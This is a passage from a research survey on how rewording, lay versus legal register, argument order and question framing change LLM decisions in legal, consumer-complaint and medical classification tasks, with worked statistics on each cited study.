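By the same conversion as before, an accuracy of 65% corresponds to an MCC of about 0.30, far above the 0.023 for the bar complaints. The comparison can't show how much of this difference is due to the lawyers' language, because Semo and colleagues used BERT-type models, had almost twice as many cases and predicted a different kind of decision. Their results do show that outcomes are hard to predict from complaints even when lawyers write them. Some of the difficulty that Branting and colleagues attributed to lay writing may therefore come from predicting a case from one side's opening document.

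### Keeping the dispute the same

Comparing lay and legal accounts fairly requires laypeople and lawyers to describe the same events. In *Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022), which used no classifier, both groups explained the same problem in a mock online court, and retired judges rated some of the claims without knowing who had written them. The lay claims were worse overall. Laypeople reported fewer of the legally important details, sometimes included one without making its purpose clear, and were confused about a company's responsibility. But some lay claims were very good, and some of the lawyers' claims were poor, including ones too complex to be worth litigating.

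Laypeople therefore leave out relevant facts, even when everyone starts from the same ones. Similarly, a survey of US federal judges and court clerks, cited by Lou and Shin (2026) in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, found that self-represented litigants often omit information or bury important facts in a long narrative. A classifier may be right to give a lay account and a lawyer's account different labels if only one of them mentions the decisive fact.

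*DLawBench* (2026), a test of how LLMs handle legal consultations, deliberately preserves the difference between lay and legal accounts. Legal annotators turned 461 Chinese and US cases into pairs of accounts. One is written in the client's colloquial voice and follows what the client told the court, while the other follows what the court found. Automated checks flagged legal jargon in the client's version. Basing that version on the client's claims is realistic, since clients often believe things that a court later rejects, but it means that the two accounts differ in content as well as register.

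*Beyond Expert Benchmarks*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, comes much closer to isolating register. It takes scenarios from LegalBench, the collection of legal tasks by Guha and colleagues, and uses each in three versions. The expert version is the original. The "naive-calm" version puts it in ordinary language, and the "naive-distressed" version rewrites the calm one as an upset person might. Only the scenario changes, while the instructions and the scoring stay the same. An invented set of three shows the idea:

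- Expert: "The landlord changed the locks without serving written notice."
- Naive-calm: "My landlord changed the locks and didn't write to me first."
- Naive-distressed: "He changed the locks!! I got NOTHING in writing, not one letter, and I don't know what to do."

The effect varied greatly among the three frontier models tested. Wording made almost no difference to one model's performance, while another's fell significantly and kept falling as the language moved further from the expert version. Lay language therefore isn't an obstacle for every current model, and a firm can't infer how well one model will perform from tests on another.

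The changed answers fell into four patterns. In one, distressed wording improved the answer by adding emphasis that made the situation clearer. In the invented example, "NOTHING in writing, not one letter" draws attention to the missing notice, which may be the fact the answer depends on.

Because the distressed version is a rewrite of the calm one, comparing the two is a reasonable test of emotional language. But the distressed version also contains any mistakes carried over from the calm one, so the decline from expert to distressed could partly reflect meaning lost in rewriting. The test also lacks a paraphrase in the expert register as a control.

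These rewrites are easier than real lay accounts in one important way, because a legal expert has already chosen the facts in the LegalBench scenario and the lay versions are meant to keep them. The rewrites therefore test whether a model understands ordinary language about a well-selected set of facts. Priest's reworded financial complaints, covered in the next section, start from consumer complaints instead.

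Lou and Shin argue that such selection is a large part of a lawyer's work. In their terms, existing legal benchmarks measure an upper bound on performance, because a lawyer has already arranged the facts and removed the irrelevant ones. Access to justice depends on the lower bound, which is how well a model handles what an unrepresented person types. Their general point is persuasive, but "upper bound" is too strong if distressed wording sometimes improves a model's answers.

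They illustrated the gap with 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law exams, and three small OpenAI models. In one test they added a typing error to every second, third or fourth word. In another they put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before and after the question, and in a third they scattered such sentences through it. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed.

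With 100 questions, a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%, so the rankings are weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Most people also make fewer errors than one in every four words. Typing errors and scenery don't change the register, because the question keeps its legal vocabulary, so a model could pass these tests and still misunderstand a tenant who writes "kicked out" instead of "evicted".

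### Legal language without a lawyer

Self-represented people can now ask an LLM to write in legal language for them. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that, excluding prisoners' petitions, plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.3% of US federal civil cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards. Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints about civil rights and certain other statutory claims. Excluding complaints on standard court forms, 13.9% of those filed after the release showed such signs, after subtracting the rate at which the method flagged complaints filed before it.

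The flagged complaints cited more law than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. This doesn't show that AI drafting harmed anyone's case, because the flagged complaints came more often from first-time filers, whose claims may have been weaker to begin with. The method also can't confirm that a plaintiff used AI, because it detects a style of writing.

Legal language has probably become a less reliable sign of legal help, which could mislead a classifier. In older complaints, a page full of citations usually meant that a lawyer had also chosen the facts. A classifier trained on those complaints might have learned to associate citations with stronger cases, and would then overestimate the strength of an AI-drafted complaint that cites the law but lacks a necessary fact.

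Judges may still prefer to read such documents. Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) reports that the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary in England and Wales, told peers that many judges find AI-assisted submissions "more helpful, easier to digest". This is compatible with the American figures, since a judge can understand a weak claim more quickly and still dismiss it.

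### Where wording ends and argument begins

Lawyers also argue about what the facts mean. If a tenant's lawyer adds that a notice was invalid because it arrived two days late, the events are the same but the court has a new legal reason to consider. The invariance condition allows a classifier to change its answer because of this argument, but not because the lawyer words the same argument more elegantly.

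In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied how far arguments sway LLMs that act as judges. They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four LLMs, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments. Another LLM then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and decided who should win. The researchers tested 20 versions of this AI judge, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately.

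If the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time, because the researchers assigned the sides at random. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, they define persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

An advocate who wins 70 trials out of 100 has a value of (70 − 30)/200, or 0.2. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of 58–71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

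Some of this influence is proper. Suttle says in Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* (2026) that without openness to persuasion there would be "no point in letting the parties argue their case". But a judge may reward skilled presentation as well as good reasons, so Suttle and Lillis tried to separate legal content from rhetorical form.

In one test, some advocates received a summary of the arguments from the real case. If content persuaded the judges, this should have helped the weaker advocates catch up. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but not by a statistically significant amount for any of them. In a further test, GPT-4o argued against itself before four judges, with only one side seeing the summary, and GPT-5.1 did the same. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, but only the 68% result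 was significant on its own.

Content therefore seems to matter a little. The effect of form is still unknown, because the advocates differed in both their points and their prose, and the researchers didn't rewrite any argument in a different style while keeping its points the same. A test using reworded versions of the 1,200 existing arguments could measure this effect.

The order of presentation is easier to change without adding content. Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. This changed the winner in 11% of trials judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% of those judged by GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting. The other judges fell in between.

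Some of these changes might have happened without the reversal. Without arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer to a case 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of trials, which is more than the 11% that changed after the reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs could disagree in up to about 6% of trials, but reversing the order changed 18% of its results. Order therefore probably mattered for Claude, but the evidence for Gemini is weak. Running the same arguments twice in the same order would be a better control, since arguments may make a model's answers more or less stable.

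*AFL-Law*, a set of tests based on 100 Indian Supreme Court cases, measures how often a model changes its verdict when the case description favours one side. It treats such framing as legally irrelevant, which is fair if the framing only adds loaded adjectives. But if the framing also supplies a reason or omits an inconvenient fact, a changed verdict may be justified.

### How human readers compare

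A program can't fairly be expected to ignore differences that also sway every human reader. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to choose the more persuasive of two arguments for the same side. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. The AI judges found GPT-5.1's arguments the most persuasive and GPT-4o's the least. Both graduates also rated GPT-5.1 highest, but neither put GPT-4o last. The AI judges may be responding to features that lawyers don't value, but the graduates agreed too little to be a good standard of comparison.

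Lawyers can also treat a claimant differently because of who wrote the claim. Quintanilla, Allen and Hirt (2017), in *The Signaling Effect of Pro se Status*, gave people a file about a programmer who alleged that her employer had refused her a promotion because of her sex. The versions of the file differed only in whether they described her as having a lawyer or representing herself. The readers imagined advising the employer and chose an opening settlement offer of up to $75,000.

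| Readers | Average offer, no lawyer | Average offer, with lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 157 members of the public | $38,721 | $33,806 |
| 198 law students | $22,327 | $26,020 |
| 39 employment lawyers | $19,792 | $34,829 |

Only the lawyers' difference was clearly significant. After adjusting for the readers' gender, it was about $13,450 (95% confidence interval roughly $3,600 to $23,200). Quintanilla and colleagues attribute the lower offers to negative stereotypes that people learn in the legal profession. But two-thirds of these lawyers mostly represented defendants. They may have thought just as well of the claimant and her case but offered less as a bargaining tactic, because claimants without lawyers usually do worse in court.

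This experiment varied whether the claimant had a lawyer, but the memoranda and trial summary were in professional language in both cases, so it did not directly test how lawyers respond to plain or emotional wording. The result still suggests a risk in training data. If not having a lawyer lowers settlements or success rates, a classifier trained on past outcomes could learn to treat lay language as a sign of a weak case, because lay language and the absence of a lawyer often occur together.

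Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, compared people and models more directly, but they varied the instructions rather than the text being judged. They asked people and five LLMs to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it. For each task, they compared a basic instruction with nine altered versions, with changes such as misspelled labels, reordered labels or a request for a confidence score.

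New labels changed the answers of both people and models. Typing errors and reversed labels affected people less than models. Still, reversing the labels produced a statistically significant change in how people rated offensiveness, and one set of misspelled labels did the same for emotions. The human results also contain more random variation, because only ten people answered for each text and instruction, compared with 100 answers from each model.

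Li and colleagues give some reason to expect people to handle superficial changes to a task better than models do. But neither they nor Quintanilla and colleagues gave readers the same legal problem in both expert and lay language. The three-version scenarios from *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* would suit such a comparison. Each lawyer would see only one version of a scenario, so that they couldn't recall an earlier answer. A second group of lawyers would also read the expert version, to measure how often two lawyers disagree when the wording is the same.

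## Language models deciding reworded consumer complaints

A bank could have a language model read customers' complaints and decide which deserve a refund. Customers with the same problem should get the same remedy, however they write. Priest tested three systems and found that complaints written in styles typical of different ages and social backgrounds were almost equally successful on average. But the systems sometimes awarded money for one version of a complaint and not for another.

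### Matched guises and the design of the test

The matched-guise method goes back to a 1960 study of reactions to spoken languages by the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues. Bilingual speakers read the same passage in English and in French, and listeners in Montreal rated each voice without knowing that they were hearing every speaker twice. Each version is called a guise. Because the speaker and the content stay the same, a difference between the two ratings should come from the language. Priest cites a 2024 study that used matched guises on LLMs. The models judged speakers of African American English more harshly, but not when the prompt mentioned race explicitly.

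Priest's guises are writing styles. The complaints came from a public database run by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. An LLM rewrote each one as a person of a certain age (young or old), setting (urban, suburban or rural), education (high school or college) and socioeconomic status (low, middle or high) might write it. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 styles. An invented pair shows the idea:

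- "The bank hit me with its $35 fee twice for one payment and won't fix it."
- "The bank applied its $35 fee twice to a single payment and has declined to correct this."

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each wrote a full set of 36 versions, with instructions to keep every fact, allegation and request. These two models and Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy such as correcting a record, and a monetary remedy. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each decided only its own versions and returned a single choice, while Jev decided both sets and returned a probability for each remedy.

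Priest explored the data with 2,000 complaints, then registered the main hypotheses so that they could not be chosen to fit the test results. Priest tested them once, on 1,000 new complaints that yielded 72,000 rewritten texts. The registration covered the direction of the style gaps, but Priest added the disagreement rates and the breakdown of variance described below after seeing the main results.

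### Small average gaps and larger individual differences

Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies, and 9 of the 12 registered comparisons supported this. Remedies did not differ between urban, suburban and rural styles. In the 1,000 new complaints, the largest gap between groups of styles in how often they received money was 0.47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.83), or about 5 extra payments per 1,000 complaints. This gap came from GPT-4o-mini, which awarded money more often to complaints in the college style.

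When Priest pooled all 3,000 complaints, GPT-4o-mini's gap between high- and low-status versions was larger, at 0.84 percentage points. Monetary remedies are rare, so this gap means low-status versions received them about 8% less often than high-status ones, which might well matter to a bank that handles millions of complaints.

Individual complaints varied more. The table shows the chance that two styles of the same complaint led to different decisions about money, and the share of complaints whose 36 versions did not all lead to the same decision.

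| Decider | Versions awarded money | Two versions disagree | Complaints not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% and 11.4% | 3.3% and 2.6% | 10.0–12.6% |

Jev has two figures because it decided both sets of versions. To make the comparison fair, Priest had Jev award money to the versions with the highest probability of a monetary remedy, up to the number of awards the GPT model had made.

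Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average gap, just as they do in accuracy. Suppose a system decides 1,000 complaints, each in a college style and a high-school style:

| Decision | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Money for both versions | 80 |
| Money for the college version only | 21 |
| Money for the high-school version only | 17 |
| Money for neither | 882 |

Of 1,000 complaints, the college-style version wins money in 101 and the high-school-style version in 97, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. But the two versions receive different decisions in 38 cases, or 3.8%. Only the college version wins money in 21 of these, and only the high-school version in the other 17. An audit that compared only group averages would miss nearly all 38, including the 17 in which the high-school version did better.

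The disagreements are also concentrated in a minority of complaints. GPT-4o-mini made the same decision on all 36 versions of 85.4% of complaints. Among the other 14.6%, two versions of a complaint received different decisions about 26% of the time (3.8/14.6), roughly the rate expected if 5 or 6 of the 36 versions received a different decision from the rest. Style could therefore affect whether a customer would get money in about one in seven complaints.

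Random variation probably accounts for some of these differences. When GPT-4o-mini decided identical texts again two days later, 2.8% of its decisions changed, though that figure can't simply be subtracted from the 3.8% because it counts changes between any of the three remedies. Priest reports no repeat run for GPT-5-mini. Its high rate of 6.3% doesn't seem to come from the rewritten texts, since Jev's decisions differed on only 2.6% of pairs from the same set. Either GPT-5-mini is more sensitive to wording or its decisions are more random.

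### Register or rewording as such

Jev's probabilities make it possible to compare the effect of style with other causes. Priest measured how far apart two sets of probabilities, p and q, are by their total-variation distance:

TV = ½ × (|p₀ − q₀| + |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂|).

The subscripts stand for the three remedies. If one version gets probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and another gets 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08, the distance is ½ × (0.06 + 0.03 + 0.03) = 0.06. This means that 6 percentage points of probability have moved from the first remedy to the other two.

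| What differs between the two scorings | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same text scored twice) | 0.021 |
| Remedies listed in reverse order | 0.058 |
| Paraphrase in the same style | 0.091 |
| Paraphrase in a different style | 0.092 |

Reversing the order of the remedies in the prompt shifted Jev's probabilities well over half as far as rewriting the whole complaint did, and it changed Jev's top remedy for 15% of texts. Rewrites that suggested a different kind of writer shifted the probabilities only 1.1% further than rewrites that suggested the same kind. Yang and colleagues found something similar in medical questions, where a neutral paraphrase changed almost as many answers as swapping the patient's gender.

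The last two rows do have a weakness. Both compare a text by GPT-4o-mini with one by GPT-5-mini, because each model wrote only one version per style. Any consistent difference between the two writers therefore adds to both distances and could hide an effect of style. Priest therefore also divided up the variance in Jev's probability of a monetary remedy among versions of the same complaint:

- 47% came from which model had rewritten the complaint.
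- 39% was specific to one complaint in one style by one rewriting model, and so mostly reflects the particular wording.
- 12% came from the order of the options and random variation.
- 1.6% came from style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites.

The first of these also appears in actual decisions. When Jev chose its most probable remedy, it awarded money to 6.6% of GPT-4o-mini's versions and 7.9% of GPT-5-mini's. The complaints, styles and decider were the same, but switching the rewriting model made more than twice as much difference as switching between any two social styles. If a rewording test uses a single LLM to write its paraphrases, researchers could easily mistake the effect of that LLM's usual wording for the effect of a register.

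These results suggest that the instability is mostly a reaction to rewording itself. The 1.6% measures only the effect of which social group a style is meant to suggest, so the full effect of register could be larger. The 39% could include style effects that appeared in only one model's rewrites, and part of the 47% would be a difference of register if GPT-5-mini writes more formally than GPT-4o-mini in all 36 styles.

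### Delivery, structure and content

The average gaps are small, but Priest also investigated what might cause them. Jev scored every version on 19 attributes in three families: delivery (how the complaint sounds, including vocabulary, grammar and politeness), structure (how it is organised, such as whether the events are in order) and content (what it alleges, such as the evidence and the harm). The rewrites changed delivery a great deal. Style explained 73% of the variation in vocabulary among versions of the same complaint, but at most 2.3% of the variation in any content attribute.

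A statistical method called Gelbach's decomposition then divided the gaps among the attributes. The contribution of an attribute is

(its difference between the two styles) × (the change in remedy that goes with one unit of it, holding the other attributes fixed).

Remedies are scored 0, 1 or 2, from no action to money. For example, if college versions score 0.4 higher on vocabulary, and each unit of vocabulary goes with a 0.02 increase in the remedy score, vocabulary contributes 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 to the remedy score.

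| GPT-4o-mini's gap | Total | Delivery | Structure | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College over high school | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| High over low status | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Delivery, which should be irrelevant, contributed roughly four to seven times as much to the gaps as content, but structure contributed nearly as much as delivery. A complaint that puts events in order makes it easier to see what the bank did wrong, so favouring such complaints may be more justified than favouring long words. The decomposition can't prove that any of these attributes caused the gaps, because they tend to change together and the scores came from a model.

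The education gap was 0.053 for versions whose intended education level Jev could identify and 0.009 for the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o-mini was poor at guessing the writer's age and education, labelling 96% of the versions "young" and 92% "college", but its decisions still responded to style. Asking a model to identify the writer is therefore a poor test of whether it treats writers differently. Priest also tried rewriting every complaint into one standard style, which is discussed with the other remedies in a later section.

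### Checking that the systems respond to facts

As positive controls, Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit 200 complaints in ways that should change the remedy. One edit added a documented bank error that had cost the customer a specific sum. Another made the problem the customer's own mistake, or a result of terms the customer had agreed to.

| Decider | Effect of adding a bank error | Effect of blaming the customer | Total span | Span ÷ largest style gap |
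|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.17 | −0.41 | 1.58 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.89 | −0.39 | 1.28 | 387 |
| Jev | +0.76 | −0.30 | 1.06 | 75 |

All three systems clearly responded to the facts. The ratios in the last column are less informative than they look, because they divide a large effect by an average in which opposite changes cancel out. GPT-5-mini has by far the highest ratio because its largest style gap was only about 0.003. It responded less to the facts than GPT-4o-mini did and was the least stable of the three on individual complaints.

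The edits were also easy to notice, since a sentence about a documented bank error comes close to stating the decision. They changed more than the facts, because Jev rated the versions that blamed the customer as less confident and less coherent. Multiplying every dollar amount by ten had a much smaller effect, raising the share of complaints awarded money by 6 to 12 percentage points for the GPT models.

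### Checking that the rewrites kept the facts

Two other LLMs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared rewrites with the original complaints without seeing the decisions. The main sample contained all 36 of GPT-4o-mini's versions of each of 40 complaints. Claude flagged a change that could reasonably affect the remedy in 3.3% of versions, and GPT-5.2 flagged one in 11.7%. At least one model flagged 13.2% of versions, and both flagged 1.8%.

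The auditors gave the same verdict on 84.5% of versions, which sounds high. But if two auditors each flag few texts, they will agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The auditors' kappa was 0.16, which implies a chance agreement of about 82%. They agreed only slightly more often than two auditors flagging versions at random at the same rates would have. Each had caught at least 98% of the deliberate edits to the facts, so they could recognise obvious changes but often disagreed about subtle ones.

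Changed facts could explain all the instability. If 13.2% of versions contain a material change, about a quarter of all pairs include at least one, far more than the 3.8% of pairs that received different decisions. Priest therefore removed the flagged versions and any with altered dollar amounts, leaving an average of 30 of the 36 versions per complaint. GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on these complaints fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, and Jev's from 3.3% to 3.0%. This is good evidence that the factual errors the auditors could detect were not the main cause. Both auditors may have missed other errors, however, and with only 40 complaints, the estimate for Jev still allows for a substantial effect.

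### Simulated writers and unknown remedies

The 36 styles are GPT-4o-mini's imitations of how groups of people write. Real customers with little education may write quite differently, and they may leave out facts, as lay complainants often do. The rewrites did not vary dialect or simulate second-language writing. The gaps between real groups could be larger or smaller than the ones Priest found.

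Nobody knows the correct remedy for these complaints. According to the prompt, banks had historically paid money in 2.6% of cases, but GPT-4o-mini awarded it to 8.6% of versions and GPT-5-mini to 11.4%. The 2.6% is only what the firms reported, so neither the banks' record nor the models' decisions can serve as the right answer. The invariance condition can be applied without knowing the right answer, but it assumes that the facts justify only one remedy. Some complaints may be so borderline that two careful people would also disagree, but Priest did not have people decide them.

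The choice of models and prompt also limits how far the results apply. Both GPT models are small, and larger current models may be less affected by rewording. GPT-4o-mini also wrote many of the texts it judged, and all the results come from one prompt.

### Rewording the instruction instead of the case

Priest kept each system's instructions fixed and reworded the complaint, much as *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* did with lay versions of LegalBench scenarios. Other researchers keep the case fixed and reword the instruction. The difference matters in practice because customers write the complaints, while the bank writes the instruction. If rewording the instruction changes 10% of the labels, the bank has to find out which wording works best. It can then use that wording for any two customers with the same complaint.

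Rewording an instruction can change the labels a model assigns. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reports a test in which an LLM labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. Another model reworded the instruction three times, keeping all the definitions and numerical thresholds. The new labels matched the originals for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks. On the full scale of exposure, 96–98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original level, but a single step can cross the threshold between the two labels.

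In other cases the instruction affects only the form of the answer. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four topics and answer in JSON, giving the topic and some supporting words from the text. They used one original instruction and three rewordings, then compared the topics the models chose. They included answers with faulty JSON if they could still identify a topic.

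| Model | Readable JSON, original instruction | Readable JSON, three rewordings | Same topic as original, three rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 31.2%, 97.9%, 30.9% | 94.1%, 95.4%, 95.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8%, 27.8%, 96.0% | 82.7%, 91.9%, 93.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 96.0%, 97.5%, 96.8% | 91.8%, 92.8%, 90.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.2% | 28.9%, 88.6%, 14.1% | 20.4%, 30.4%, 35.4% |

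Two of the rewordings broke Qwen's output format but left about 95% of its topic labels unchanged. In one example, Qwen correctly labelled a golf story "Sports" but left out the brackets around a list, so a program could not read the answer. Mistral kept the format under every wording but changed more topic labels than Qwen did. How well a model follows the format is therefore a poor guide to how stable its decisions are.

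As a control, Maiti and Chowdhury also ran the original instruction three times. Qwen gave the same topic in all three runs for 97.7% of items, so the rewording probably caused some of its changes. Llama did so for only 87.8%, so its smaller changes could be mostly random. Olmo gave the same topic for only 34.0% of items, but it produced readable JSON in all three runs for only 34.7%, so missing output may explain much of its apparent inconsistency.

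### When a wrong format looks like a changed label

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, studied the same fault with 150 queries, five rewordings of each and five compact models. On tasks that called for only a label or a single choice, about 22% of the answers to reworded queries contained the correct label, and about 78% contained none of the permitted answers. Many models had started replying in ordinary prose. This happened even at temperature 0, and the type of task predicted it better than the choice of model did. The 78% does not measure how often decisions changed, because a prose answer may express the right decision in other words.

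Suppose a program checks a model's answers for an exact match with "refund" or "explanation". If the model first answers "refund" and later writes "The customer should get her money back," the program finds no label in the second answer. Recording this as a change would wrongly count it as a reversed decision, when only the format is different.

The error can be large. Suppose a tester rewords the instruction for 200 complaints, with these results:

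| Answer after rewording | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Valid label, same remedy | 144 |
| Valid label, different remedy | 6 |
| Prose, same remedy | 48 |
| Prose, different remedy | 2 |

Counting every prose answer as a changed label gives a change rate of (6 + 48 + 2)/200, or 28%. Reading the answers would show that only 8 remedies (6 + 2) had changed, or 4%. Leaving out the prose answers also gives 4% here (6/150), but it would understate the change rate if the model tended to switch to prose on difficult complaints.

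Searching the prose for a label is risky as well. "A refund isn't justified, so an explanation is enough" contains both labels, and a program that stops at the first one will record the wrong remedy. It is safest to report unreadable answers separately and have a person read a sample of them. The program's strictness also matters. In Maiti and Chowdhury's test, only 13.6% of Qwen's answers to the original instruction contained only JSON, so a program that accepted no extra text would have rejected most of the answers that a less strict one could read.

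Format errors are unlikely to explain Priest's results. The GPT models had to return the remedy as a 0, 1 or 2 in a fixed structure, and Jev returned probabilities for the same three options.

### Asking a legal question in nine ways

Framing a question differently can change a model's answer much more than rewording an instruction does, particularly if the question contains a negation. American judges often interpret a word in a contract or statute as ordinary people would understand it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a case about an in-ground trampoline, a federal judge asked LLMs for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether such answers are stable. They asked 15 models about each of 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a damaged GPS unit counts as a car "accessory", in nine ways.

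The correct answer word varied with the phrasing of the question, even though the facts and the policy stayed the same. If John is covered, the correct answer is yes to "Is John covered?", no to "Is John not covered?", and yes to "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" The invariance condition therefore applies to the judgment (covered or not covered), and a consistent model has to change its answer word to keep that judgment the same.

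All nine questions produced the same judgment in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. For GPT-4, they agreed in 5 of 138 disputes. With the largest Llama models, adding "not" to a statement and asking whether the model agreed with it changed the share of "covered" judgments by about 45 percentage points.

These figures overstate how erratic the models were, because one misunderstood question is enough to prevent a unanimous result. GPT-4 gave the same judgment on at least seven of the nine questions in 125 of the 138 disputes, and about 18% of its answers differed from its majority judgment. The question that shifted its probabilities most combined "disagree" with "not", a combination that Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge is hard for people too.

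A program that always answered "yes", or "A" when given lettered options, would judge John covered on five of the questions and not covered on the other four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama also split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, so its conflicting answers probably didn't reflect different judgments about the insurance.

The models' answers also varied between questions without negation. Across all the models, answers to the plain yes-or-no question contradicted the majority judgment in 9% of cases. Reversing only the word order, to "no or yes", raised this to 13%. Even without the four most problematic questions, answers were unanimous in only 33% of cases. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could try different questions until a model gave the desired answer, which they call "prompt shopping".

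The researchers avoided unreadable answers by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's first word. This always yields a judgment, but sometimes one that the model would probably not have given. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, "no" 0.1 and other words 0.7, the method records a "yes". When the researchers read all 1,242 written answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they found only 14 in which the model might not have chosen one of the options offered, so this was a minor issue for the larger models.

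An earlier study by the law professor Jonathan Choi used an LLM to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. Each paraphrase reworded the scenario and the question together, so the effects of the two can't be separated. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that Choi reports the spread of the models' answers but not how often the final verdict changed. The objection is sound, since a verdict can stay the same after a large shift in probability or change after a tiny one.

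Most of the models in the nine-question test had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found GPT-5 fairly robust to different ways of asking a question when it used reasoning. Its judgments still matched ordinary people's poorly, so a judge who asked it the same question in several ways could get a consistent answer that most people would reject.

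## Medical, financial and scientific text

Rewording also changes the labels that classifiers assign in medicine, finance and scientific review. The size of the effect depends on the model and on how freely the tester rewrote the text. Small open models lost about ten percentage points of accuracy on medical exam cases retold by simulated patients, while frontier models lost little or nothing on triage cases reworded under stricter control. The direction of the changes also differs between studies, even within medicine.

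### Patients' messages in a different tone

Clinicians write notes in the third person and in technical terms, while patients write about themselves in everyday words. Some medical terms also have a different everyday meaning. "Acute" describes an illness that starts suddenly, but many patients use it to mean "severe". Wrong triage labels can keep sick people at home or fill a clinic with people who didn't need to come.

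In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. An LLM swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the message sound unsure or more dramatic ("colourful"). Simple programs made five other edits, such as adding typing errors or putting everything in capitals.

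Each model answered every message three times. Another LLM recorded whether each answer recommended self-care at home, a visit, or a resource such as a test or referral. Recommendations sometimes change even when a model is given the same message again, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened. The table shows the remaining changes in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

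| Edit | Self-care | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Capital letters changed the self-care advice by 5.4 points more than repetition did, although they left every word the same. Part of the 12.9 points for colourful tone therefore probably comes from editing the text at all. The study has no neutral paraphrase to measure that part properly. When Yang and colleagues added such a control to an earlier study of patients' gender and style, few of the effects remained significant.

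Gourabathina and colleagues emphasise changes towards less care, but they do not report changes towards more care separately, so the net direction is unclear. After colourful edits, wrongly reduced care on the self-care question rose by 5.9 points. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, which suggests that the edits corrected about as many errors as they caused. Clinicians supplied reference answers for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts, but they did not judge the reworded messages, which might have led a doctor to change some recommendations too.

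### Whether doctors change their advice too

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 36 medical students and four models. Three students read each of the 800 texts, and no student saw two versions of a case. The researchers concluded that the models reacted more to changes in gender and style, while the students reacted more when an LLM had turned a case into a conversation or a summary. When reading summaries, the students recommended fewer tests and more self-care, perhaps because the summaries obscured or understated some details.

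The conclusion about gender and style relies on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. Its maximum is higher when the answers are more varied. A reader who never changes an answer scores 0.97 bits if they recommend self-care to 40% of patients, but only 0.14 bits if they recommend it to 2%. The models almost never recommended self-care, so they could have scored below the students even if they had never changed an answer.

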